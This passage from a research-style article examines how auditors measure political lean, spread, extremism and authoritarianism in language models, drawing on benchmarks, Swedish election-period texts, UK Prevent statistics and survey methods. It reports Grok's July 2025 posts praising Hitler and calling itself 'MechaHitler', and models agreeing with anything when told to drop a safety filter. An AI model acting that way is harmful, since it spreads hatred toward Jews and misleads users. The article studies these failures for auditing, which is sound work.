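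The researchers think this is because the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. If they are right, the models look moderate beside the justices largely because they have no discernible view of most cases. Mistral Nemo before instruction tuning is an extreme example. It answered "support" to every survey question when that option came first and "oppose" to every question when the order was reversed, so averaging over both orders would score it as exactly centrist.

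### Grok's balanced averages

Free-text answers can be neutral, which makes it easier to tell a model that gives neutral answers from one whose liberal and conservative answers cancel out. The same researchers took 1,019 political conversations that US users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gave the users' questions to five other models. Three judge models labelled each response conservative, neutral or liberal. The results cover the 883 conversations for which all three judges gave valid labels. The net lean is the percentage of liberal responses minus the percentage of conservative ones. The variance, calculated here from the published percentages, counts conservative as +1, neutral as 0 and liberal as −1.

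| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net lean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT responses | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 | 0.33 |

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast is the closest model to the original GPT responses by net lean, but a third of its responses were one-sided, compared with a fifth of the originals. It also had the highest conservative rate of any model. According to the paper's text, Grok had the lowest neutral rate too, but the paper's table lists a slightly lower one for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's one-sided responses show up in its net lean because they were mostly liberal, while Grok's liberal and conservative responses partly cancelled each other out.

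Some of Grok's conservative responses may not be conservative in any ordinary sense. The judges gave that label to 59.4% of its responses to the 66 prompts about alternate histories involving the Nazis. These make up roughly a third of all its conservative responses. None of the three available labels fits a story about a Nazi victory well, whether the story glorifies the regime or merely describes it. Grok had already posted in the persona of Hitler in July 2025, so an auditor would want to read these responses. The judges' agreement was modest, at 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

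*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models with 20 role-play scenarios, each in four stages. In one, the model's city has declared itself a sanctuary for immigrants, and a friend says that they must protect their neighbours. In later stages, the model faces deadlines and is asked for its "non-negotiables". Judge models score the values in each response, and these scores are combined into a single score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

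Seven models averaged between +25 and +39. Grok averaged −7.81, which was not significantly different from zero ($p = 0.27$). It would be a mistake to read this as neutrality. Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 30.83, that the test could not detect a lean of that size. The standard error is

$$\frac{30.83}{\sqrt{20}} = 6.9$$

so the average is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. GPT's standard deviation was 8.13. If Grok's had been the same, its average would have been 4.3 standard errors from zero, and the result would have been clearly significant.

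Zero may not be the right midpoint either. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced response, the judges scored it at +15.5 on average. Grok's average is 3.4 standard errors to the right of that score, but this is only weak evidence of a right-wing lean because it rests on a single balanced response.

Khetan and Khetan describe Grok's standard deviation as nearly four times that of most other models. Their table supports this only for GPT and one version of Qwen. DeepSeek's standard deviation was 25.38, and Grok's was about twice the median of the other seven. The scenarios push models to commit to a position, so the spread is probably larger than it would be for ordinary questions.

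### Swedish writing tasks

The largest of these studies comes from Sweden. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) collected texts from six models in the weeks before the parliamentary election of September 2026. It combined 107 political proposals, such as an aviation tax, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a tweet. Each combination had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable wording, for a total of 148,302 prompts across the six models. A judge model rated the texts from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against). The researchers had not finished checking its ratings against human ones when they published.

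Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) names Grok as the exception. But the other five reached the middle in different ways. With the neutral wording, GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. DeepSeek did so on only 11, and on 38 it wrote mostly texts with no opposing arguments. Grok's figures were 9 and 50. Some of the proposals are left-wing and others right-wing, so a model that argues for all of them can still score near the centre.

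These one-sided texts may not reflect political views. No model wrote mostly against any proposal under the neutral wording. One of the neutral prompts is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which encourages a favourable answer. A model that simply follows instructions would produce strong arguments on both sides of politics.

The comparison with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties has a different weakness. Each party's position on a proposal is −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that was neutral on every proposal would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The models' distances all fell in this range, from 1.45 to 1.92, and no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Grok was 1.49 points from both the Social Democrats and the Moderates, who lead the opposing blocs.

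Grok's differences from the other models are much clearer on single issues. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03. But even a score for one issue can hide cancellation. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Its score was

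$$\frac{2 \times 11 + 1 - 17 - 2 \times 20}{74} = -0.46$$

which looks like mild opposition. In fact 31 of the 74 texts gave only one side of the argument, and they didn't all give the same side.

### Interpreting a high spread

An auditor can use the spread of a model's answers to distinguish neutral answers from strong ones that cancel out, but only if the scale has a neutral value or the questions range from mild proposals to drastic ones. The auditor should also ask about each issue several times, as Bruinsma and colleagues did. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the model has different views on different issues or just answers inconsistently.

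Spread measures how much a model's positions vary across issues, not how extreme they are. A model that takes the most right-wing position available on every issue has a spread of zero, as does a model that is neutral on every issue. A model can also have a high spread without holding any extreme view. If the coding allows only +1 and −1, mild support for gun control and mild support for more police receive scores at opposite ends of the scale.

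A high spread is not a fault either. Bruinsma and colleagues describe Sweden's Social Democrats, the country's largest party, as slightly left of centre on the economy but increasingly right-wing on crime and defence. A model that agreed with the party on everything would have a fairly high spread on a left-right scale. In the American survey, a model that answered like the median voter would have a variance of 0.79, above the present average of 0.60. Training models to reduce this variance would make them more like strong partisans.

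Spread also can't identify an idiosyncratic profile, because very different profiles can have the same spread. Voters at (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) have the same spread around their own averages, although they take opposite positions on both issues. To find out whether a model's profile is idiosyncratic, an auditor has to list its positions issue by issue and check how many real voters or parties hold the same combination.

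## Extremism as distance, as method and as rejection of pluralism

An auditor looking for extremism first has to decide what counts as extreme. Researchers use the word in at least four senses, and a person can be extreme in one and ordinary in the others.

*Distance* is how far someone's policy positions lie from the political centre of their time and country. A left-right score can measure distance along the left-right axis if its questions separate extreme positions from moderate ones, which they often don't. Someone who wants to abolish all taxes and someone who wants to trim the top rate may both strongly agree that high earners pay too much tax, and both then get the maximum score of +2.

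*Violence* is about method and covers both accepting violence for political ends and dehumanisation, which means describing a group of people as vermin, a disease or something else less than human. People have killed for left-wing causes, right-wing causes and causes that are neither, so a scoring key can't sensibly count an answer that endorses killing as left or right.

*Anti-pluralism* is the refusal to accept that opponents may organise, compete for power and win. Communist and fascist governments both banned their rivals, so a left-right score can't measure this either, and political scientists rate parties for it separately. It overlaps with authoritarianism, but someone can want to outlaw the other party without caring much about obedience or conformity in general.

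*Closed-minded certainty* means treating a belief, whatever its content, as beyond doubt and dismissing contrary evidence without considering it. A left-right score reflects this only incidentally. People who are certain tend to choose "strongly agree" over "agree", which moves a consistent left-winger further left. For someone with mixed views, the stronger answers may cancel out.

### Hard cases

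| Case | Distance | Violence | Anti-pluralism | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful campaigner for abolishing all taxes | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| Centrist on policy who endorses killing politicians | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| William Lloyd Garrison, American abolitionist, in 1831 | Yes then, no now | No | Arguably not | Yes |
| Admirer of both neo-Nazi and jihadist killers | Yes, but hard to place | Yes | Yes | Often not |

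A tax campaigner with a radical aim may still write pamphlets, stand for election and accept defeat. A model that argues for the campaigner's position is only expressing an unusual opinion. A centrist may want to keep taxes and immigration roughly where they are, but also think someone should shoot the politicians who stand in the way. A left-right score would place the campaigner far from the centre and the centrist at it, even though only the centrist endorses violence.

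Garrison demanded the immediate end of slavery when very few white Americans did. He rejected violence, but he told his readers that he would not equivocate, and in 1854 he burned a copy of the US Constitution because it protected slavery. He was rejecting the country's political rules, but those rules gave enslaved people no part in politics, so it seems wrong to call him anti-pluralist. A view's distance from the political centre depends on what the centre accepts at the time, and in 1831 it tolerated slavery. An auditor who treats certainty or distance from the centre as a fault in itself would therefore have to fault Garrison.

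The British authorities have a category for cases like the mixture of neo-Nazi and jihadist ideas. Prevent, the UK government's programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists, takes referrals from teachers, police officers, relatives and others who are worried about someone. A panel called Channel decides whether to take on the more serious cases. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) records 8,778 referrals in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, of which 424 (5%) concerned multiple ideologies with none dominant.

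Referrals to the UK's anti-terror scheme reached a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025, about 20% of them for extreme right-wing views and 8% for Islamist extremism, according to Rennolds (2026), in *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*. Cases involving multiple ideologies occur but are uncommon, making up 353 referrals, or 3%, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*.

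Mixed cases can look far more common if one adds the referrals with no identified ideology, which make up 56% of the total. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) attributes these referrals to an "increasingly fragmented ideological landscape", but having no ideology is different from having several. The panels evidently distinguish between the two, since in the year to March 2025 they took on 25% of the mixed cases and 26% of the Islamist ones, but only 7% of those with no ideology.

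Universities seem to see more mixed cases than Islamist or extreme right-wing ones. Figures published by England's Office for Students in 2026 show 100 escalated cases with "mixed, unclear and unstable" ideologies, 50 Islamist cases and 45 extreme right-wing cases. But the mixed category includes both people who hold several ideologies and people whose ideology nobody could establish. National figures also depend on how cases are categorised. The Home Office listed 18% of the cases that Channel took on in the year to March 2024 as having a "conflicted" ideology. A year later, under new categories and a new way of counting cases, it listed 7% as having multiple ideologies.

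The Office for Students' *Managing unclear ideologies in Prevent-related cases* describes universities struggling to choose a category because students combine elements of several ideologies or drift between them. An auditor who asks a judge model to label every response left, neutral or right will have the same trouble. The document also says that staff don't need a category to refer someone. A judge model could likewise flag a response as violent without deciding whether it is left or right.

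### Scales for radicalism and militancy

Psychologists have built questionnaires that measure support for violence without using left and right. One of the most widely used is the Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales, by Sophia Moskalenko and Clark McCauley. Respondents first say which group matters most to them, such as their country, ethnic group or religion, and then answer every question with that group in mind. The activism items cover legal acts, such as donating money. The radicalism items cover illegal or violent ones. In the four-item version in *Transnational evaluation of the Sympathy for Violent Radicalization Scale*, respondents rate how far they agree that they would:

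- go on supporting an organisation that fights for the group's rights even if it sometimes breaks the law
- go on supporting it even if it sometimes resorts to violence
- join a protest against the group's oppression even if it might turn violent
- attack police officers whom they saw beating members of the group

Because respondents choose the group, the scale works for causes that don't fall on the left-right line. *Regaining power* describes a study of people who objected to COVID-19 restrictions, in which the items referred to the respondent's own opinion on how to handle the pandemic instead of a group. But the items barely distinguish just causes from unjust ones. Many abolitionists would have agreed with the first item, since helping people escape from slavery was illegal.

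The early evidence for the scale came from small samples. *Is radicalization a family issue?* lists two from Moskalenko and McCauley's work, 140 students in the United States and 146 in Ukraine. Some people can't answer the scale because no group is most important to them. *The imprisonment-extremism nexus* reports that when researchers gave it to people around the time of their release from prison, 15% said they had no such group in the first interview and 25% said so in a later one.

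A language model has no group of this kind either, and it can't attack a police officer. An auditor would probably do better with the Sympathy for Radicalization Scale, which *Away from violence* uses alongside the other scales. It measures how respondents feel about violent acts by other people, and a model can express approval of those acts just as a person can.

Lazar Stankov, Gerard Saucier and colleagues started from the writings of militant groups with very different ideologies. They turned recurring themes into statements and found that agreement with them fell into three clusters. "Proviolence" includes the idea that revenge justifies killing. "Vile world" is the belief that the present world is miserable and corrupt, and "divine power" is the belief that God or heaven will reward or rescue the faithful. They called the three together the militant extremist mindset. Only the first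 cluster is alarming by itself, since a devout pacifist could agree with much of the other two, so an auditor using this scale should report the three scores separately.

### How many people support political violence

Opinion surveys usually ask about violence more bluntly, and small changes in the question produce very different answers. In one well-known question, the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason ask how justified it is for the respondent's party to use violence to pursue its goals. Respondents choose one of five options, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers count everything above "not at all" as support.

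Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, point out that a person who picks an option at random will therefore count as a supporter four times out of five. In one of their experiments, 31% of respondents couldn't name the state in which a story they had just read took place. If nobody at all supported violence but these respondents answered at random, the survey would report

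$$0.31 \times 0.8 = 24.8\%$$

support. Another problem is that "violence" might mean a shove at a protest to one respondent and murder to another.

Westwood and colleagues instead described specific assaults and murders, and asked respondents either to choose between justified and unjustified or to answer on a scale with a neutral midpoint. Their median estimate of support was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier surveys. The designers of the original question replied that both teams' experiments link violent views to partisan conflict, so these views are more than a general taste for aggression. That may be true, but it doesn't justify the 18.5% estimate. Westwood and colleagues also found that careless answers inflate the links between support for violence and other traits fourfold.

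Follow-up questions also seem to help. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes a survey in which an AI system probed people's answers, and far fewer endorsed violence than in recent polls. An auditor can likewise ask a language model to clarify its answers.

*Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (Wintemute, Crawford et al., 2026) reports a 2022 survey of 8,620 American adults. Between 2.7% and 3.6% of each party group, including independents and leaners, considered political violence in general usually or always justified. People in the middle gave this answer about as often as committed partisans. However, 4.3% of strong Democrats also considered violence usually or always justified to return Donald Trump to the presidency, and few of them can have meant it. If stray answers are that common, they could account for most of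 the reported support for violence in general.

Wintemute and colleagues checked for careless respondents by removing 447 people who claimed to use news outlets that don't exist, and got similar results. But the details they give are mostly about differences between groups, which wouldn't change if carelessness added the same amount to every group.

Nearly a third of respondents (32.8%) considered violence usually or always justified for at least one of 17 specific aims, of which each person saw 13. By 2024 the figure was 26.2%, according to *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*. An "at least one" figure is very sensitive to stray answers. If every respondent had an independent 3% chance of one on each question, the share with at least one would be

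$$1 - 0.97^{13} = 33\%$$

The real answers are not all noise, because support varies with the aim in ways that make political sense. When the aim was to stop illegal immigration, for example, support was 26.6% among strong Republicans and 7.0% among strong Democrats. But the calculation shows a problem for model audits, because an auditor who fails any model that gives at least one extreme response will fail more models if the test is longer. The tail rate avoids this problem because it is a share of all responses.

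Anti-pluralism is much more common than support for violence. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports an American survey in which 18.5% supported censoring partisan media and 12.2% supported ignoring court decisions that favour the other party, while 1.7% supported political murder. A test that covered only violence would miss most people who support breaking democratic rules.

### Whether the two extremes resemble each other

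According to horseshoe theory, the far left and the far right are closer to each other than either is to the centre. Few researchers defend this as a claim about policy. The psychologists Jan-Willem van Prooijen and André Krouwel make a narrower claim about ways of thinking. They argue that people at both extremes tend to feel more distress than moderates, see politics in simpler terms, be more confident in their own judgement and be less tolerant of other groups and opinions. Critics such as John Jost reply that dogmatism and intolerance of ambiguity are more common on the right than on the left.

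Both patterns could exist together. A researcher can test for them by fitting a curve to some trait $y$, with $x$ as the left-right position:

$$y = b_0 + b_1x + b_2x^2$$

If the extremes resemble each other, the trait rises toward both ends and $b_2$ is positive. If one side has more of the trait than the other, $b_1$ differs from zero.

A positive $b_2$ is weaker evidence than it looks, as the survey by Wintemute and colleagues illustrates. These are the shares who considered violence usually or always justified for at least one aim:

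| Strong Democrat | Weaker Democrat | Middle | Weaker Republican | Strong Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 35.3% | 49.5% |

With positions from −2 to +2, the best-fitting curve has $b_1 = 5.6$ and $b_2 = 2.1$. A horseshoe requires the trait to be higher at each end than in the middle, but strong Democrats were below the middle group, and nearly all of the bend comes from strong Republicans. A positive coefficient on the squared term, $b_2$, is therefore not enough to establish a horseshoe.

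These figures don't disprove van Prooijen and Krouwel's claim, which is about thinking styles. Strong party loyalty also isn't the same as extreme ideology, though Wintemute and colleagues found a similar pattern for self-described ideology. They also say that the Republican lead depends on the list of aims. The aim with the most support among strong Republicans was "to reinforce the police", at 40.8%, and some respondents may have pictured lawful force. Strong Republicans and strong Democrats did not differ significantly in their willingness to kill someone for a political aim, at 2.5% and 2.0%.

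It is safest for an audit to measure violence, anti-pluralism and certainty on both the left and the right, then compare the results. An auditor who assumes horseshoe theory is true might treat any move away from the centre as a move toward violence, and one who assumes that only the right is dangerous might not test the left at all.

### What "strongly agree" measures

Auditors often treat "strongly agree" as a more extreme position than "agree". Törnberg and Schimmel's scoring gives −2 to a person who strongly agrees that factories need stricter pollution rules, and −1 to a person who agrees that the state should own every factory. It therefore places the supporter of regulation further left than the supporter of full state ownership.

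Some people also choose the ends of a scale by habit, whatever the subject. Psychologists call this extreme response style. A simple way to picture it is to treat each answer $x$ as the person's real position $\theta$ multiplied by a habit of emphasis $k$:

$$x = k\theta$$

A person with a mild position of 0.5 and an emphatic style ($k = 2$) gives an answer of 1. A person with a strong position of 2 and a reserved style ($k = 0.5$) gives the same answer, so political answers alone can't distinguish the two.

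An auditor can estimate $k$ by including questions that almost nobody feels strongly about, such as whether tea is better than coffee. A model that strongly agrees or disagrees on these too is probably just emphatic. It also helps to put the extremity into the statement instead of the answer, for example by asking whether the government should tighten pollution limits, close the worst factories, or close all factories. Agreeing with the last of these is an extreme position even when the model expresses it mildly.

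With language models, the auditor's prompt can also set the style. If the prompt forbids hedging, every answer becomes more emphatic, even though the model's position may be unchanged.

### Stance, position and emotion in users' messages

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, keeps several of these quantities apart, although the subject is what users write to chatbots and not what chatbots reply. The study covers 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, read the users' messages and first decided whether each was political, and then whether the user took a position of their own. Only if the user did so did it score the message:

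- economic position, from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right)
- social position, on the same scale
- emotional charge, from 0 (calm) to 3 (hostile, or "us against them")

Zu then calculated extremity as the distance from the centre of the two axes. A user who scores −2 on economics and +2 on social issues would average zero on a single left-right scale, but is as far from the centre as the scoring allows.

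Users took a position in only 8.2% of the political conversations in WildChat, the largest of the three collections, and in 27.8% of those in ShareChat, which consists of conversations that users chose to publish. In the rest, users mostly wanted information, a draft or a summary. If the judge had scored those messages as 0 instead of first checking for a position, most users would have looked like centrists.

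Extremity and emotion can also change when the left-right direction is unclear. After the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump, American users took positions more often, wrote more emotionally and moved further from the centre. Zu treats the results on direction as secondary because they are less stable. Economic position scores from a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated only moderately with the first judge's (0.71), so the scores are better suited to averages than to single messages.

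Even these scores would miss a centrist user who calmly endorses killing politicians. The message could score zero on both axes and zero for emotion. Extremity here means distance from the center, so an auditor would need a separate rating for violence.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, published a series of antisemitic posts. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. xAI deleted many of the posts and apologised on 12 July, blaming a change to the bot's instructions that had been active for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said this had led the bot to echo extremist posts by users, and that the fault was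 independent of the underlying language model.

Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing language models, then tested xAI's new model, Grok 4. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports four models' answers to 2,500 political statements. A judge model rated each answer from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing), and Promptfoo counted ratings of 0.17 or lower and 0.83 or higher as extreme.

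| Model | Average score | Extreme answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.745 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.718 | 57.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.655 | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.646 | 38.7% |

Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 have almost the same average position, slightly left of centre, but Grok gave far more answers near the ends of the scale. Its answers gave equally firm support to lower corporate taxes and to companies sharing their profits with workers. 2.1% of Grok's answers were near the centre, compared with 16.1% of Claude's.

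"Extreme" has a weak meaning here, though, because four of the scale's seven points count as extreme, including plain "left-wing" and "right-wing". Support for a national minimum wage of $15 an hour, a mainstream Democratic policy, got the most left-wing score possible. The models also had to agree or disagree in one clear sentence, without hedging, which Promptfoo concedes might partly explain Grok's results. The 67.9% probably reflects emphasis in large part. It is also unclear which judge produced the scores, because Promptfoo names GPT-4o in one place, GPT-4.1 in another and GPT-5 in the published settings. When each of the four models judged all the answers, their scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, so the choice of judge may not matter much.

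The posts and the test involved different versions of Grok under different conditions. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts, which presumably came from Grok 3. The bot on X was replying to users in public under xAI's instructions, whereas Promptfoo sent its statements directly to the model with its own prompt. Promptfoo suggests that the instruction to be "politically incorrect" may have made Grok contrarian, but its published settings don't include that instruction. The instruction can't explain the test results unless xAI also adds it to developers' requests.

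Promptfoo's findings don't conflict with the news coverage, although Promptfoo presents them as a correction to it and accuses it of cherry-picking shocking examples. A model could respond moderately to all 2,500 statements, which cover subjects such as taxes, healthcare, immigration and technology companies, and still praise Hitler when a user on X provoked it. The posts were extreme because they expressed hatred of Jews and admiration for a mass murderer, and Promptfoo's scale has no rating for either.

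## Authoritarianism as a separate dimension

Psychologists have measured sympathy for authoritarian rule since the 1940s and now have dozens of questionnaires for it. Researchers have recently begun giving these questionnaires to language models. The results depend a good deal on which questionnaire they use, because most measure authoritarianism on the political right.

### The F-scale and its successors

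The philosopher Theodor Adorno and three psychologists introduced the F-scale (F for fascism) in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950). They hoped to identify people who would be receptive to fascism without asking about it openly, so they wrote statements about everyday attitudes. One is that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn, and another is that people divide into the weak and the strong. The statements covered nine supposed traits of an authoritarian personality, including superstition, cynicism and an exaggerated concern with sex.

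The scale's best-known flaw is that agreement with any of the original statements raised the score. Someone who politely agrees with whatever an interviewer reads out would score as a potential fascist. Later versions added reversed statements, such as "Most people can be trusted", where agreement lowers the score. This helps, but *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) points out that agreeing with a reversed statement may not measure the opposite of authoritarianism.

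In 1981 the psychologist Bob Altemeyer published the Right-Wing Authoritarianism scale (RWA), which kept only three of the nine traits. *Authoritarian submission* is a general willingness to accept what the authorities say and do what they ask. *Authoritarian aggression* is support for harming people when a proper authority approves of it. *Conventionalism* is a strong commitment to society's traditional norms. RWA is still the most popular measure of authoritarianism.

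Altemeyer used "right-wing" to mean attached to the established authorities, whoever they are. When researchers gave the scale to people in the Soviet Union shortly before its collapse, high scorers tended to favour communist principles such as equal distribution. But in Western countries, where traditional norms are mostly conservative, most high scorers are conservative too.

Many of Altemeyer's statements combine several attitudes. In the German version, one statement is in favor of keeping to old traditions, obeying the leaders and getting rid of troublemakers. A person who likes the traditions but dislikes the rest has no good answer. The psychologist Friedrich Funke therefore wrote a 12-item version in 2005 that measures submission, aggression and conventionalism separately.

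*Social dominance orientation*, which Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius and colleagues introduced in 1994, is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. It often goes with right-wing authoritarianism, but a person can score high on one and low on the other. A monk who obeys his abbot and considers all peoples equal would score high on submission and low on social dominance, while a businessman who takes orders from nobody and thinks the strong should rule would score low on submission and high on social dominance. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, gave language models both scales, along with questions from international opinion surveys.

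### The dispute over left-wing authoritarianism

None of these scales would reliably identify someone who wants a revolutionary government to imprison the rich. Psychologists have argued for seventy years about whether such people are a left-wing counterpart to Altemeyer's authoritarians.

Hans Eysenck argued in 1954 that communists and fascists differ on a dimension from radical to conservative but resemble each other on a second dimension, which he called tough-mindedness. Milton Rokeach and Richard Christie separately re-examined his figures and disputed that they showed communists resembling fascists in this way. Rokeach then tried to measure closed-mindedness regardless of its content. His Dogmatism scale has 40 statements, including that probably only one philosophy is correct and that compromising with political opponents betrays one's own side. A handful of communist students in Britain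 scored low on the F-scale and high on dogmatism, as he had expected.

But Rokeach's scale mostly measures certainty, so someone who is certain that nobody should have power over anyone else can score high on it. It also has no reversed statements, so, like the F-scale, it gives high scores to people who agree with everything.

In the 1990s, Altemeyer wrote his own questionnaire to identify left-wing authoritarians, whom he defined as people who submit to revolutionary authorities and are aggressive on their behalf. He compared the left-wing authoritarian to the Loch Ness monster after almost none of the Canadians who took the questionnaire scored high.

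Thomas Costello and colleagues revived the idea in 2022 with a 39-item scale developed on more than 7,000 respondents. It has three parts. *Antihierarchical aggression* is support for punishing those at the top and overthrowing the established order by force. *Anticonventionalism* is intolerance of people with traditional values, and *top-down censorship* is a wish for the authorities to suppress offensive or right-wing speech. High scorers were less dogmatic than right-wing authoritarians, but they more strongly favoured centralised state control. They were also more likely to report taking part in political violence.

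One objection is that people who want to overthrow a hierarchy are not submitting to it. Revolutionaries may well obey their own leaders, but the scale barely measures that, and only the censorship part comes close to Altemeyer's idea of submission. A second objection is that many of the statements express left-wing opinions about wealth or conservatives, so a person can score higher just by being left-wing. This is a fair criticism, but it applies equally to RWA, which includes statements about religion and tradition. It also means that comparing totals on the two scales can't establish which side is more authoritarian, because a 4 on one does not correspond to a 4 on the other.

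*The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) calls left-wing authoritarianism "more contested" but cites studies that link it to support for censorship and revolutionary violence. These links are weaker evidence than they seem, because Costello's scale includes questions about both.

An auditor can leave open much of the dispute among psychologists about whether left-wing authoritarians are common among voters. A language model can write a defence of left-wing dictatorship even if hardly any voters would agree with it, and communist governments have published plenty of text for it to learn from. The auditor only needs questions that would detect such a defence.

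### The compass's social axis

The Political Compass contains a few questions of this kind but mixes them with many others. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructs the test's scoring and shows that 43 of the 62 propositions affect the social score, 18 affect the economic score and one affects neither. Some of the social propositions are about coercion, such as whether a one-party state has the advantage of avoiding arguments that delay progress. Others are about moral tradition, such as whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral.

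Switching from one extreme answer to the other on a social proposition moves the score by about 0.47 points on average, on a 20-point scale. If a model went from strongly rejecting the claim about the one-party state to strongly endorsing it, its score would therefore move by about half a point.

To see how the mixture can mislead, suppose that 25 of the 43 propositions were about moral tradition and 18 about coercion. A secular communist might give the most libertarian answer to all 25 and the most authoritarian answer to all 18. Each answer is worth about half of 0.47 in one direction or the other, so the score would be roughly

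$$(18 - 25) \times \frac{0.47}{2} = -1.6$$

which is on the libertarian side. A devout believer who disapproves of extramarital sex but opposes all state coercion would score +1.6, on the authoritarian side. The numbers 25 and 18 are invented, but the problem arises whenever questions about tradition outnumber questions about coercion. The axis works better for governments that combine coercion with traditional morality, as Stalin's did when it banned abortion.

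*Navigating the digital spectrum* tests how this works with language models. The researchers told eight Gemma and Qwen models to answer as if they held the views of each corner of the compass, then calculated the share of answers that pointed in the assigned direction. They balanced the social figure so that a model gets 50% if it agrees with everything or answers at random. The smallest model was at 50% throughout, so the table averages the other seven. The study reports the last row, and the other rows are averages of its published figures.

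| Assigned views | Economic answers in the assigned direction | Social answers in the assigned direction |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 70% | 79% |
| Libertarian right | 68% | 63% |
| Authoritarian right | 62% | 67% |
| Authoritarian left | 74% | 48% |

The models moved left on economics when told to be authoritarian left, more consistently than for any other role. On the social axis they did no better than chance, and only the largest Gemma model got above 50%, at 53%. But the same models gave authoritarian answers fairly often when given a right-wing role.

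About three-quarters of the models' social answers in the authoritarian-left role were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", so the models were answering emphatically but in different directions. They weren't refusing, either. In a follow-up where they explained their answers, a search for refusal phrases matched only 0.04% of the explanations on social propositions.

The explanations suggest two causes. The first is the scoring. One Gemma model, in its authoritarian-left role, rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. The compass counts this as a libertarian answer, but a committed Stalinist could have given it too. The second is that the model may have played a humane socialist instead of an authoritarian one. It also rejected "an eye for an eye" and recommended rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime, which is harder to blame on the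 compass because left-wing dictatorships have punished people very harshly. The study can't establish how much each cause contributes, or whether training data or safety training explains the second.

A model that tends to agree with any statement can also score as authoritarian. In some prompts, the researchers told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this moved all 12 model versions toward the authoritarian end, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points. With no role assigned, agreement with the claim about the one-party state rose by an average of 1.22 steps on the four-option answer scale, and agreement that astrology explains many things rose by 1.20. Favouring dictatorship would not explain the change on astrology, so the models were probably agreeing with whatever statement they were given.

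Researchers at the University of Edinburgh's Neuropolitics Lab tested GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok on both Altemeyer's right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale and Costello's left-wing authoritarianism scale. According to Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, whose software ran the study, the models answered more than 10,000 questions in total, under instructions that ranged from having no political bias to being an extremely liberal or extremely conservative American. With neutral instructions, their RWA scores were about half those of typical people. As extreme conservatives, they scored unrealistically high on RWA and lower than real people on left-wing authoritarianism. As extreme liberals, some models came close to real people's scores on left-wing authoritarianism, though results varied a good deal between companies' models.

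Models can therefore produce left-wing authoritarian answers when the questionnaire tests for them. The comparison with the compass is loose because the models and assigned roles were different. The scores also reflect what a model has learned about how extreme liberals and conservatives answer, which may differ from what it would write without an assigned role. Repeated answers varied very little, which shows only that the models played their roles consistently.

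### Questionnaires and realistic requests

Einwiller and colleagues tested whether a model that gives authoritarian answers to a questionnaire also writes authoritarian text. They ran their AuAu benchmark, which measures authoritarianism in four ways, on 17 models from the United States, Europe, Russia and China.

The first is a set of closed questionnaires. The researchers collected 15 instruments, including the F-scale, Rokeach's Dogmatism scale, Altemeyer's scale and several of its successors, and had each model choose a level of agreement with every statement. In the second, the models reasoned about the same statements in prose. Three judge models from different parts of the world rated each answer, and an answer counted as authoritarian only if all three agreed.

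For the third approach, the researchers turned each of Funke's 12 statements into ten short scenarios, or *vignettes*, and asked the models to choose among five actions. For the last, they used 1,000 realistic requests that didn't require a particular viewpoint, such as one for a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. A judge model checked whether each response expressed submission, aggression or conventionalism without enough criticism.

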